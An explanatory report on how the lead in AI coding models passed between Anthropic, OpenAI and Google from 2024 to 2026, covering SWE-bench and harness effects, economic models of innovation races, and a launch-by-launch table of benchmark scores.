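# How the lead in AI coding passed between frontier labs, 2024 to 2026

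## The labs, the tests and what it means to lead

Since mid-2024, the best AI model for writing software has usually come from one of two American companies, Anthropic or OpenAI, with Google close behind and occasionally ahead. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google makes Gemini. All three are frontier labs, meaning they train models at or near the best current level. Their models are general-purpose, but programmers can use them to find bugs, add features or rewrite old programs in newer languages.

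Most programmers do this through a coding agent, a program that lets the model open files, change them and run commands. Anthropic's agent is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex. Google's was Gemini CLI until 2026, when the company moved its effort to Antigravity and set June 18 as the last day of Gemini CLI for individual subscribers and free users. Other companies also build on the labs' models. The most important for this history is Cursor, a code editor whose makers choose among those models.

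According to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), Claude Code began as a side project of Anthropic employee Boris Cherny, and engineers across the company used it internally for months. Cherny told Platformer that Anthropic had not known early on whether it wanted to build products at all, but that any product had to involve coding, because that would help the company build better coding models and study safety.

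### One task, from bug report to grade

Most claims about who leads rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. The most influential family of coding benchmarks began with *SWE-bench*, by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023). They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from twelve popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and kept the 2,294 that had resolved a reported problem and included tests to prove it. Each became a task in which a model has to solve the same problem.

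OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a good example. A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that a function named kernS crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1). The bug report contained a few lines of code that reproduced the crash and the error message "local variable 'kern' referenced before assignment". Python raises this error when a function uses a variable before giving it a value.

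The model gets only the text of the report and a copy of the whole SymPy repository (the project's collection of files) as it stood before the human repair. Finding the code to change is a good part of the work. Across the original benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues counted an average of 438,000 lines of code per repository and about 33 lines changed per human repair.

Anthropic described a typical run, on a different task, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet took twelve steps. The model looked through the repository and wrote and ran a short script that reproduced the fault. It then edited the source code, ran the script again and submitted its change. Other runs took more than a hundred steps, and in some the model kept trying until it reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

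The model submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. The evaluator applies the patch to the repository and runs two groups of tests that the model has never seen. The first group failed before the human repair and passed after it. For the SymPy bug, this group has a single check, that kernS applied to (2\*x)/(x-1) returns 2\*x/(x-1). The second group passed both before and after the repair, so it catches a patch that fixes one function but breaks another. The model solves the task only if every test in both groups passes, with no partial credit.

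Because a model can't see the tests, it can submit a patch that passes its own script but fails them. Anthropic found that some of these failures were deserved, because the model had covered up a symptom when the code needed a deeper change. It thought others were less fair, because the patch solved the reported problem but did not match the original tests.

A model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves. Three benchmarks come up again and again:

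- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks of the kind just described, which OpenAI and the original researchers selected with the help of 93 software developers to weed out unclear reports and unfair tests.
- SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and Deng and Da (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, say that its problems may take a professional hours or days.
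- The tasks in Terminal-Bench are jobs done at a computer's command line, such as configuring a network, analysing data or dealing with a security hole.

A model that leads on SWE-bench Verified has fixed the most bugs, mostly small ones, in well-known Python projects. Each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a one-point lead is five bugs. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of the benchmark's bugs in under an hour, and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django.

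The tests also change while keeping their names, so scores from different versions do not belong in one ranking. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists five versions of Terminal-Bench between May 2025 and August 2026. In October 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cut the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro from 731 to 642.

### The harness

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it needs other software to fetch the files it requests, run the commands it proposes and return the results. This software is called the harness, though many researchers say "scaffold". *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) defines the harness as everything around the model: the standing instructions, the tools the model can call, the way their output returns to it, and the way a conversation is trimmed when it grows too long. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses released as products.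 mini-SWE-agent is a minimal harness that gives the model a single tool for running commands and does no trimming.

A coding score depends on both the model and the harness it runs in. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a set of retests by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), includes results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had reported at 57.7%. CAIS measured 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 50.5% in Terminus-2, a plain command-line harness that CAIS used for every lab's models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

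Which model leads depends on which results are used. OpenAI's is ahead by 4.3 points on the labs' own figures, while Anthropic's is ahead by 6.2 points in the common harness. The common harness is probably the fair test for comparing bare models. But CAIS also found that GPT models consistently do better in Codex, which many of OpenAI's customers use, so the common harness leaves out an advantage those customers have.

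The harness sometimes matters for mundane reasons. Brand and Denain saw models fail tasks because they could not use the tools provided, and they note that labs tune their models for some harnesses more than others. Liu and Han traced a small Chinese model's deficit of 8 to 9 points in the OpenCode harness to answers that hit a length limit and that OpenCode did not continue. Computing resources and time limits also matter. Two agents with different resource budgets and time limits, as Anthropic put it, "aren't taking the same test". In February 2026, the research institute Epoch AI gave its independent retest, *SWE-bench Verified*, a better harness, new environments and higher limits, and the models' scores rose significantly.

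The general size of the effect is less settled. In 2024 it could be very large. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of an easier SWE-bench subset in an early harness and 28.3% in the best one. Liu and Han's results from October 2026 show a much smaller effect. They ran seven models in three harnesses and, unlike most earlier researchers, also repeated runs with nothing changed. No harness was best across the models. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 whichever harness it ran in.

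That is good evidence that many advertised harness gains are noise. It does not refute the CAIS result, though, because CAIS found the gap with GPT models in Codex, and Liu and Han tested neither Codex nor any OpenAI model. They also found exceptions in both directions. OpenCode did badly with one model but beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another. Even a small harness effect matters when scores are close. On the third version of Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% in Codex and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 33.8% in Claude Code, so those scores don't show which model is better.

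SWE-bench's maintainers address this with two rankings, one for systems of any design and one for models all run in the same minimal harness. On other benchmarks, the reader has to check which harness each model used.

### Four meanings of "leading"

A statement that some lab leads in AI coding can mean at least four things.

Leading usually means having the highest launch score, which is the benchmark result a lab publishes for its own model on launch day. Launch scores appear before other results and are the most widely repeated. The lab chooses the benchmark, the harness and the settings, so a launch score can flatter the model even when the lab is honest.

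Leading can also mean having the highest score in an outside retest, where someone other than the lab runs the models. The leader in a retest can differ from the leader in the launch scores, as with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Retests also differ in which models come first. In late 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, first on *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, followed by models from Google and OpenAI. Dan and colleagues ranked two Anthropic models highest on their revised SWE-bench Pro. These results don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different tasks and compared different sets of models.

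Developers' preference is another separate matter, which shows up in votes, surveys, usage and spending. It partly reflects qualities that a hidden test cannot measure. In Anthropic's *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers*, Cursor co-founder Michael Truell mentions whether the model writes clean code, what it is like to use, and even its personality. Developers also care about price and speed. For all these reasons, they may prefer a model that scores lower on benchmarks.

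Finally, a lab may lead by having the strongest unreleased model. Every model exists inside its lab before it goes on sale, so the private ranking of labs may differ from the public one. Outsiders can't test unreleased models, so most of the evidence about them is what the labs choose to disclose. The line between released and unreleased is a little blurred, because a company can offer a system to customers without letting other people's software call it. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* labels such systems "No publicly available API".

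Whichever meaning is in play, it also matters who holds the lead, a model or a company. The table that Dan and colleagues published makes the difference easy to see:

| Model | Company | Harness | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Claude Code | 99.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Claude Code | 99.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | mini-SWE-agent | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Codex | 96.9% |

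Opus 5 leads the next model, also from Anthropic, by 0.3 points, or about two of the 642 tasks. Anthropic leads the next company by 1.9 points, or about twelve tasks. If it withdrew Opus 5, it would still lead by 1.6 points. Similarly, when the leading lab releases a model that beats its own previous best, the record passes to the new model but the lab keeps its lead. Counting each new record as a change of leader therefore greatly overstates how often one lab overtook another. Whether one lab is pulling away from the others depends on the company's lead, which is the gap between its best model and the best model from any rival.

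### Why June 2024

This report begins in 2024 because before then, working programmers had little reason to care which model led. Anthropic's Claude 2 was already the best model in the original SWE-bench experiments of 2023, but it solved only 1.96% of the tasks.

The lead began to affect what people used with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on June 20, 2024. Anthropic announced it with results from an internal test much like SWE-bench, in which a model had to fix a bug or add a function in an open-source project. The new model solved 64% of the problems, and its larger predecessor, Claude 3 Opus, solved 38%. The table in Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* includes only Claude models, so the test doesn't show how Sonnet compared with OpenAI's or Google's models. Users provided better evidence. The independent developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*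 the same day that it was "likely now the single best available LLM" (large language model). Cursor had been using other models by default. Truell recalls that colleagues compared the models on the market, partly through trials on live users, and "came back surprised", and that Cursor then moved quickly to Sonnet. Anthropic published that interview and Cursor is its customer, so the praise should carry less weight, but changing the default was still a business decision.

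Anthropic followed with several more Claude models, and its two rivals released their own. Around the end of 2025, Google's Gemini led. By the spring of 2026 attention had shifted to Anthropic, whose Claude Code had gone viral, but Codex was already closing the gap when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that spring. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, which covers the whole AI business rather than just coding, describes leaders "crowned — and dethroned — every few months". By late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot all had a model at or near the top of at least one reputable coding test.

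## What economic models of innovation races predict

Economists have argued since the early 1980s about what happens once one firm in a research race gets ahead. In some of their models the follower gives up almost immediately, while in others it works harder than the leader until it catches up. The firms are equally rational in all of these models, but the races differ in whether they have a finish line, how much rivals can see of each other's work, and how easily the follower can copy the leader.

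Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, describes two possible outcomes. In "increasing dominance," the firm in front invests more in research than its rival, so its lead tends to grow. In "action-reaction," the firm behind invests more, so the race tends to stay close. A lab whose lead in AI coding kept growing would be a case of increasing dominance.

### When a small head start decides the race

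*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) makes the harshest prediction. In its simplest example, two firms compete for a patent, and the first to make the discovery takes the whole reward. A firm's chance of success at any moment depends only on how long it has been working, and neither firm can speed up. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research, but not both firms' if both continue to the end. One firm starts slightly earlier.

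The late firm then does no research at all, however small the head start. If both firms kept going, both would expect to lose money at first, but the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against an active rival. It would then have no reason to leave, and the follower, still expecting a loss, would have to drop out. Both firms can work this out in advance, so the follower does better to save its money from the start. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, because ε (epsilon) stands for an arbitrarily small amount in mathematics.

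This result is strange because the follower might have won. Discovery is partly luck, so a firm that started a week late would have nearly an even chance. It drops out because it can never become more likely to win than the leader.

Competition returns when the follower can jump ahead. In a second example, the research has two stages, and luck decides who finishes the first one. A trailing firm that gets lucky becomes the favourite, and the old leader may quit instead.

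A third example is closer to the situation of AI labs because each firm learns what its rival has done only after a delay. In each period, a firm can rest, take one step, or sprint two steps, which costs more than twice as much as taking one. If the firms are level and close enough to the finish, both sprint. A firm one step behind gambles, and a firm two or more steps behind drops out.

In a hypothetical example of this gamble, the patent is worth 100, a single step costs 10 and a sprint costs 30. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If they finish together, each has an even chance of the patent, but a leader that sprints goes past the finish line and wins outright.

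- If the leader sprints, it wins for certain and clears 70.
- If it takes the cheap step, it clears 90 when the follower quits but expects only 40 when the follower sprints.
- The follower loses 30 by sprinting against a sprinting leader, and expects to clear 20 by sprinting against a leader that takes the cheap step.

A leader that always sprinted would drive the follower out and then waste money by continuing to sprint, while one that always took the cheap step would encourage the follower to try to catch up. In the only stable arrangement, both firms choose at random, with the leader taking the cheap step 60% of the time and the follower quitting 60% of the time. The leader's expected payoff is then 70 whichever move it makes, and the follower's is zero.

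Halving the delay halves the largest deficit from which a follower will still compete, and with no delay the result is ε-preemption again. AI labs can't test each other's unreleased models, so a follower in AI coding has some room to catch up unseen. The assumption of a single prize fits less well, because a lab that launches second still sells its model and can launch another a few months later. Preemption would become more relevant if a lab could use its coding lead to speed up its own research until no other lab could catch up.

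### Whether the margin grows or shrinks

Christopher Harris and John Vickers kept the finish line but divided the race into many stages, with luck affecting how long each one takes. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Doraszelski describes such a race as typically a short, intense battle at the start, after which the winner finishes the project more or less undisturbed. A firm that falls behind cuts its effort and so falls further behind. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a later version that allows for unequal players, has the same discouragement effect in some cases.

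*Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested the Harris and Vickers model on human subjects in a laboratory and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps followers who were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players did invest more near the end, but players generally invested more as they progressed, so the tie may have had little effect. An experiment can't reproduce the conditions in a company with billions at stake, but this one was designed to match the model, and the model's central prediction still failed.

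In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) studied whether the gap between two competing firms tends to grow or shrink. They found mainly that the market tends to move towards whichever state gives the firms greater combined profits, after subtracting the cost of their efforts.

Whether the gap between a leader and a laggard grows or shrinks can depend on what the two firms would earn if they were level. Suppose the leader earns 10 a month and the laggard earns nothing. If level firms would compete on price and earn 3 each, the leader stands to lose 7 and the laggard stands to gain only 3. The leader therefore tries harder to innovate, and the gap tends to grow. If customers like having two good products and level firms would earn 6 each, the laggard stands to gain 6 and the leader stands to lose only 4, so the gap tends to shrink.

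For AI coding, this makes customers' habits important. If most developers move to whichever agent is best, a leader and a laggard probably earn more in total than two equal labs would. If many developers pay for two agents and like having both, two equal labs could earn more. Budd and colleagues also found that efforts and market structure can reinforce each other. In some equilibria the laggard works harder even though every other effect favours the leader, so profits alone don't determine which lab works harder.

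### Why level firms try hardest

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models a race with no finish line. Two firms sell to the same market indefinitely, and each research success moves a firm one step forward by cutting its costs. The process is called "step-by-step" because a laggard has to draw level before it can take the lead, whereas under leapfrogging it goes straight past.

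In this model, a firm can spend more to succeed at a higher rate, but doubling the rate quadruples the cost. Its best level of effort is proportional to how much the next success would raise the firm's value. With the first set of profits above, a level firm gains 7 a month by moving ahead, and a laggard gains 3 by drawing level. A leader that already earns nearly all the available profit gains little from another step. Level firms therefore invest the most, to escape the price competition that holds down their profits. Economists call this the escape-competition effect.

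The laggard's incentive to catch up is larger than the extra profit of 3, because it has to catch up before it can take the lead. It therefore keeps investing even when price competition leaves tied firms with no profit.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, simplified the model until they could solve it exactly. No firm can get more than one step ahead, because whenever a leader advances, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology. The leader then has no reason to do research. Write P for the leader's profit and D for the share of it that a level firm gains by getting ahead. D is 1/2 if level firms collude perfectly and split the profit, and 1 if they compete it away completely. Leaving out any other free copying, and treating future profits as worth as much as present ones, the rates of success that the firms choose are:

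- level firm: √(2DP)
- laggard: √(2DP + 2P) − √(2DP)

Moving from perfect collusion to full competition raises the innovation rate of each firm that is level with its rival by 41% and cuts the laggard's by 20%. The laggard slows down because catching up is worth less under full competition. Whether tougher competition speeds up an industry as a whole therefore depends on how much of the time its firms are level.

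In these models, laggards slow down but don't quit. There is no deadline and the first bit of research costs almost nothing, so some effort is always worthwhile. The cost assumption is too favorable to a lagging AI lab, which can't buy a tiny fraction of a frontier training run and at some point has to decide whether to pay for the next one.

The basic model also favors laggards by assuming that one success brings a firm level with the leader, however many steps behind it was. In an extension of the model, Aghion and colleagues made catching up harder with distance. Leaders and level firms did more research, because each extra step gave them some protection, while followers did less. Firms also spent less time level with each other. Much of the disagreement about runaway leaders stems from this assumption about catching up. If a lab that is a year behind can catch up by releasing one good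 model, a long lead provides little security.

### A duopoly in numbers

In the simplest step-by-step model, two firms are either level or one step apart. When they are level, each moves ahead at a rate of n per month. When one is ahead, the other catches up at a rate of c per month, where c reflects both its own research and anything it can copy.

Either of two level firms can break the tie, so a tie ends at the rate 2n and lasts 1/(2n) months on average. A lead ends at the rate c and lasts 1/c months. Over a long period, the firms must leave the level state as often as they enter it:

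(share of time level) × 2n = (share of time apart) × c

The two shares add up to one, so the share of time level is c/(2n + c).

If n = 0.2 and c = 0.5, a tie lasts two and a half months on average and a lead lasts two, so the firms are level 56% of the time and a new lead begins every four and a half months on average. Each firm is equally likely to take the next lead, so half of the new leads go to the firm that led last time. First place therefore passes from one firm to the other only about every nine months.

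These figures are averages, and the length of any one lead depends heavily on luck. About half of leads end within six weeks, and about one in twenty lasts more than six months, so a single six-month lead would be weak evidence that anything about the race had changed.

Fierce competition can produce a market in which one firm is usually ahead. By the same formula, going from perfect collusion to full competition in the 2005 model reduces the share of time that firms are level from 27% to 17% and makes the average lead last 25% longer. Level firms compete so hard that one soon pulls ahead, and the firm behind has less incentive to catch up, so it takes longer to do so.

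Aghion and colleagues tested the idea using data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited. As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell. The average technology gap, measured as each firm's distance in productivity from the best firm in its industry, was larger in more competitive industries, as the model predicts. This measure doesn't show how long the top firm led or how close the runner-up was, but the result makes it harder to treat a persistent gap as proof of weak competition.

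The model so far rules out a runaway because the lead can never exceed one step. Now suppose the leader can keep advancing at the rate n while the laggard closes one step at a time at the rate c. With the same numbers, the average lead lengthens from two months to a little over three, and the firms are level 43% of the time. In this simple model, a close race becomes a runaway when the leader is faster than the laggard, and there is no longer any stable pattern. For example, a leader that advances at 0.5 steps a month against a laggard's 0.25 has an even chance of never losing a one-step lead.

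### Alternating leads with no reaction at all

Release schedules alone can produce a run of short leads, so such a run does not show that the labs are spurring each other on.

Two equally good labs can keep trading the lead without reacting to each other. Suppose each improves by 14 points a year on some index of ability and releases a model every three months, with the two schedules six weeks apart. Whenever one lab launches a model, its rival's newest is six weeks old, so the new model leads by six weeks of progress, or 1.75 points. First place therefore changes hands with every release, eight times a year.

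This is the null case, the pattern we would expect from staggered releases alone. Frequent changes of lead show that two labs are within a few weeks or months of each other, but not that they are in neck-and-neck competition in the economists' sense, where firms invest more because they are level. To show that, we would need evidence that a lab changes its spending, plans or launch dates when a rival overtakes it.

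The null case also shows that a longer lead need not be a larger one or belong to a better lab. If two equally good labs alternate launches, with Lab B always launching four weeks after Lab A and Lab A nine weeks after Lab B, then Lab B leads by 1.1 points for nine weeks and Lab A leads by 2.4 points for four. Lab B's lead is smaller because it launches sooner after its rival.

First place can alternate even when one lab is consistently better. Suppose launches are again evenly spaced, but one lab is always one point ahead in what it can build. It leads by 2.75 points after its own launches and trails by 0.75 after its rival's. First place still changes hands every six weeks, and only the margins show that one lab is better.

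A runaway race would look similar at first. If two labs started level and one improved by 16 points a year and the other by 14, the slower lab would keep retaking first place for about a year, by smaller and smaller margins, and then never lead again. Counting changes of leader would suggest a close contest for most of that year, but the trend in the margins would show the divergence much sooner.

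### What happened in earlier races

Doraszelski was dissatisfied with models in which a firm that falls behind competes less hard, because real firms often compete harder. One of his examples is the race to read the human genome. When the company Celera challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project sped up its work and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera had started as the underdog but still beat the project, completing a draft in 2000.

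In Doraszelski's own model, a firm's chance of making the discovery depends on its current effort and on the knowledge it has built up from past research, which may decay as staff leave. That knowledge keeps helping even if the firm eases off, so a firm with a lot of it tends to cut back. As the race goes on, the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Early in the race, however, the follower may do less if each addition to knowledge makes the next one more valuable. Doraszelski also found that total effort isn't always highest when the firms are level, which contradicts Harris and Vickers.

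The exception could matter for AI coding. If better coding models help a lab build even better ones, the leader has the early advantage.

Studies of computer hardware mostly support the idea that firms that are behind try to catch up. Doraszelski cites Khanna (1995), *Racing behavior technological evolution in the high-end computer industry*, as evidence of this. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) draws the same conclusion from Khanna and later work, and adds that firms defending a position have a weaker incentive to innovate.

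In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that disk-drive manufacturers trailing the leader innovated more, after allowing for technological opportunity, shortage of finance and the turnover of firms. A likely reason is that a leader's new product takes sales from its own old one, while a challenger's takes them from other firms. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use, and where there were many entrants.

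Other research on the same industry is less encouraging for challengers. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* covers disk drives from 1977 to 1997. Small firms brought their own innovations to market when they pioneered a new generation of drives or improved a young one, but the leaders stayed in front in mature generations. Together with Lerner's result, this suggests that a challenger's best chance comes when the technology changes.

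*Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether the payoffs to innovation in AI would produce Lerner's pattern. The comparison is reasonable in one respect, because a lab with the best coding model can hope to take customers from its competitors, as the company with the densest drive could. But the labs also use their own coding agents heavily, which makes them partly like the in-house drive makers, for whom Lerner's effect was weaker. A lab that has lost first place in the market and the lab that took it both still have a reason to improve the tools their own engineers use.

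The closest precedent may be the contest between Intel and AMD, which together sold about 95% of the processors for personal computers. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) followed it for 48 quarters, from 1993 to 2004, and measured quality by speed on benchmarks, much as people rank coding models by benchmarks now. Performance doubled about every seven quarters, but unevenly. The best chip did not improve at all in more than a fifth of quarters, and improved by over 20% in nearly a fifth.

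AMD spent 20% of its revenue on research and Intel spent 11%, so the follower did put more into research relative to its size. Intel was already ahead in average quality in 1993 and went well ahead with the Pentium. AMD narrowed the gap in 1997 but did not reach parity until the middle of 2000. Goettler and Gordon are right that technological leadership in the industry changes hands, but Intel kept this lead for at least seven years.

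The paper attributes the close contest partly to an agreement that let each company use much of the other's technology. Its model of the industry varies how much a laggard can learn from the leader. The laggard eventually fell so far behind that it gave up unless it could learn from the leader, but that learning also gave the leader less reason to innovate. This is probably the most useful finding for AI coding, since it suggests that whether a lagging lab keeps trying depends heavily on how easily labs can learn from one another.

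Goettler and Gordon estimated that without AMD, Intel would have innovated 4.2% faster, but prices would have been 50% higher and consumers would have been worse off by $12 billion a year. It would be a mistake to apply the 4.2% to AI, because the result depends on chips lasting for years. Intel had to persuade customers to replace chips they already owned, and higher profit margins made that more worthwhile. Goettler and Gordon say the result would reverse if first-time buyers arrived fast enough. Developers who pay for access to a coding model don't own an old copy that competes with the new one.

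These cases support catch-up more than preemption, but they don't show that catch-up is quick, and all but the genome race come from computer hardware. They also don't show which model fits AI labs. That depends on which of the following patterns the record matches. The numbers for the step-by-step duopoly and for staggered releases come from the worked cases above.

| Model | Length of a lead | Trend in the margin | Next leader | Laggard's effort |
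|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption without leapfrogging | Until the race ends | Grows, because only the leader is still working | The same firm | None |
| Race with delayed information | Possibly short at one step; permanent at two | Closes from one step or starts to grow | Either firm, while they are within one step | Sprints or quits at one step behind; quits at two |
| Multi-stage race with luck | Usually long | Tends to grow | Usually the same firm | Less than the leader's |
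| Duopoly driven by joint payoffs | Long if a leader and a laggard jointly do better than two equals | Moves towards the larger joint payoff | The same firm if the gap is growing | Usually less than the leader's if the gap is growing, but sometimes more |
| Step-by-step duopoly | Two months on average | None in the long run; returns to zero | Either firm, with equal odds | Less than a level firm's, and lower when price competition is fierce |
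| Race with accumulating knowledge | Long or short, in a drawn-out contest | Tends to shrink later in the race | The follower has a real chance | Eventually more than the leader's |
| Staggered releases only | Six weeks, until the rival's next launch | None; stays at 1.75 points | Always the other lab | The same whether ahead or behind |

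## Launch scores from June 2024 to December 2025

The race models differ on how long a lead lasts, how large it gets and who leads next. The labs' launch announcements are the simplest record of all three. Nearly every major coding launch from October 2024 to December 2025 included a score on SWE-bench Verified, so most of the scores can go in one list.

Taken at face value, the list shows first place passing between companies nine times in 435 days. Anthropic held it for 295 of those days, OpenAI for 118 and Google for 22. But other reasonable ways of counting give OpenAI almost half of the period or Anthropic nearly all of it, and most of the leads were too small to show that one model was better than another.

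### The record, launch by launch

The table counts a model from the day customers could use it. It uses each lab's standard score, not the scores some labs also advertised with extra computing. A lead of any size counts as first place. Each margin is the difference in points between the new model and the best model available from a rival company at the time, so a minus sign means the new model scored lower. The count of days stops at December 31, 2025.

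| Date | Company | Model | Score | Margin | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 20, 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% (internal test) | No rival tested | Not comparable |
| October 22, 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | 49.0% | +4.0 (over the best earlier system) | 101 |
| December 20, 2024 | OpenAI | o3, announced only | 71.7% | Not yet available | 0 |
| January 31, 2025 | OpenAI | o3-mini | 49.3% | +0.3 | 24 |
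| February 24, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | +13.0 | 29 |
| March 25, 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.8% | +1.5 | 22 |
| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI | o3, released | 69.1% | +5.3 | 30 |
| May 16, 2025 | OpenAI | codex-1 | 72.1% | +8.3 | 6 |
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | +0.6 | 75 |
| August 5, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | +2.4 | 2 |
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 74.9% | +0.4 | 53 |
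| September 29, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | +2.3 | 51 |
| November 18, 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | −1.0 | 0 |
| November 19, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% | +0.7 | 5 |
| November 24, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | +3.0 | 37 |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | −0.9 | 0 |

Twelve of these models set a record, but codex-1 and Opus 4.1 each took the record from a model made by the same company, so there were only ten separate periods in which one company led. Codex-1, which is easy to overlook, was a version of o3 that OpenAI tuned for programming and offered inside Codex. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT with coding-optimized Codex AI agent* (2025) dates its launch to May 16, six days before Anthropic released Claude 4.

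Secondhand timelines of these launches are often wrong. Maginative's *Anthropic Drops Claude Opus 4.1, Beats OpenAI's o3* lists o3 in first place from April until August 2025, leaving out codex-1 and both Claude 4 models. The benchmark site Codesota dates Claude Opus 4 to March 2025 with a score of 55.2%, but Anthropic released it on May 22 with a score of 72.5%.

### Level at 49%

Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a score from an internal test because SWE-bench Verified did not exist yet. OpenAI published the benchmark nearly eight weeks later, on August 13, 2024, and reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks using Agentless, the best open-source harness it had tried. In October, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reported 33.4% for the June version of Sonnet, one more task out of 500 than GPT-4o.

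The two scores came from different harnesses, so this is a poor comparison. Still, it is odd that Sonnet, which won over Cursor's engineers in June, was level with GPT-4o on the benchmark that soon became the standard measure. Either the benchmark did not measure what developers liked about Sonnet, or GPT-4o's harness helped it more.

The October update raised Sonnet's score by 15.6 points to 49.0%. Both versions ran in the same harness, which had a short prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, so the improvement came from the model. Anthropic reported that the previous best result by any system was 45%.

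OpenAI soon caught up. *From Codex to GPT-5.4* (Vaughan, 2026), a history of the company's coding models, lists a score of 48.9% for o1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. It lists 49.3% for o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model released on January 31, 2025. Under the table's rules, o3-mini's score put OpenAI ahead for 24 days by a margin of one or two tasks.

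### The model nobody could use yet

OpenAI had already announced o3 on December 20, 2024, with a score of 71.7%, almost 23 points above any model then on sale. The version it released 117 days later, on April 16, 2025, scored 69.1%.

If models count from their announcement rather than their release, OpenAI led for 153 days, from December 20, 2024, until Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on May 22, 2025. By that count, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro never held first place. Anthropic's February launch post, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, called the model state of the art on SWE-bench Verified, which was true only if unreleased models were excluded.

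The table leaves out the o3 score OpenAI announced in December 2024 because developers choosing a tool in February 2025 could not choose o3. Including the score would rank an unreleased model against other labs' released ones. The score was still evidence of what OpenAI could build, and it is probably the most informative one for judging which lab's research was ahead that winter.

### One attempt or many

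Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3%, the figure used in the table, and 70.3% with extra computing. Anthropic's advertising page, *The best AI for developers*, used the higher score.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) describes the method used for the Claude 4 models. The model makes several attempts at each bug. Anthropic discards any patch that breaks tests visible in the repository, then another model scores the remaining patches and picks one to submit. Neither step uses the hidden tests. The method raised Sonnet 4's score from 72.7% to 80.2% and Opus 4's from 72.5% to 79.4%. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* reports that parallel computing raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 77.2% to 82.0%.

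Outsiders used similar methods. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* describes a system in which Claude did the main work and OpenAI's o1 combined the results. The system solved 65.4% of the tasks, a score that is hard to credit to either lab alone.

If scores achieved with extra computing are counted, Anthropic led for 405 of the 435 days. OpenAI led for only the other 30, 24 with o3-mini and six with codex-1. No rival's launch score passed Sonnet 4's 80.2% before the end of 2025, although GPT-5.2 came within 0.2 points of it in December.

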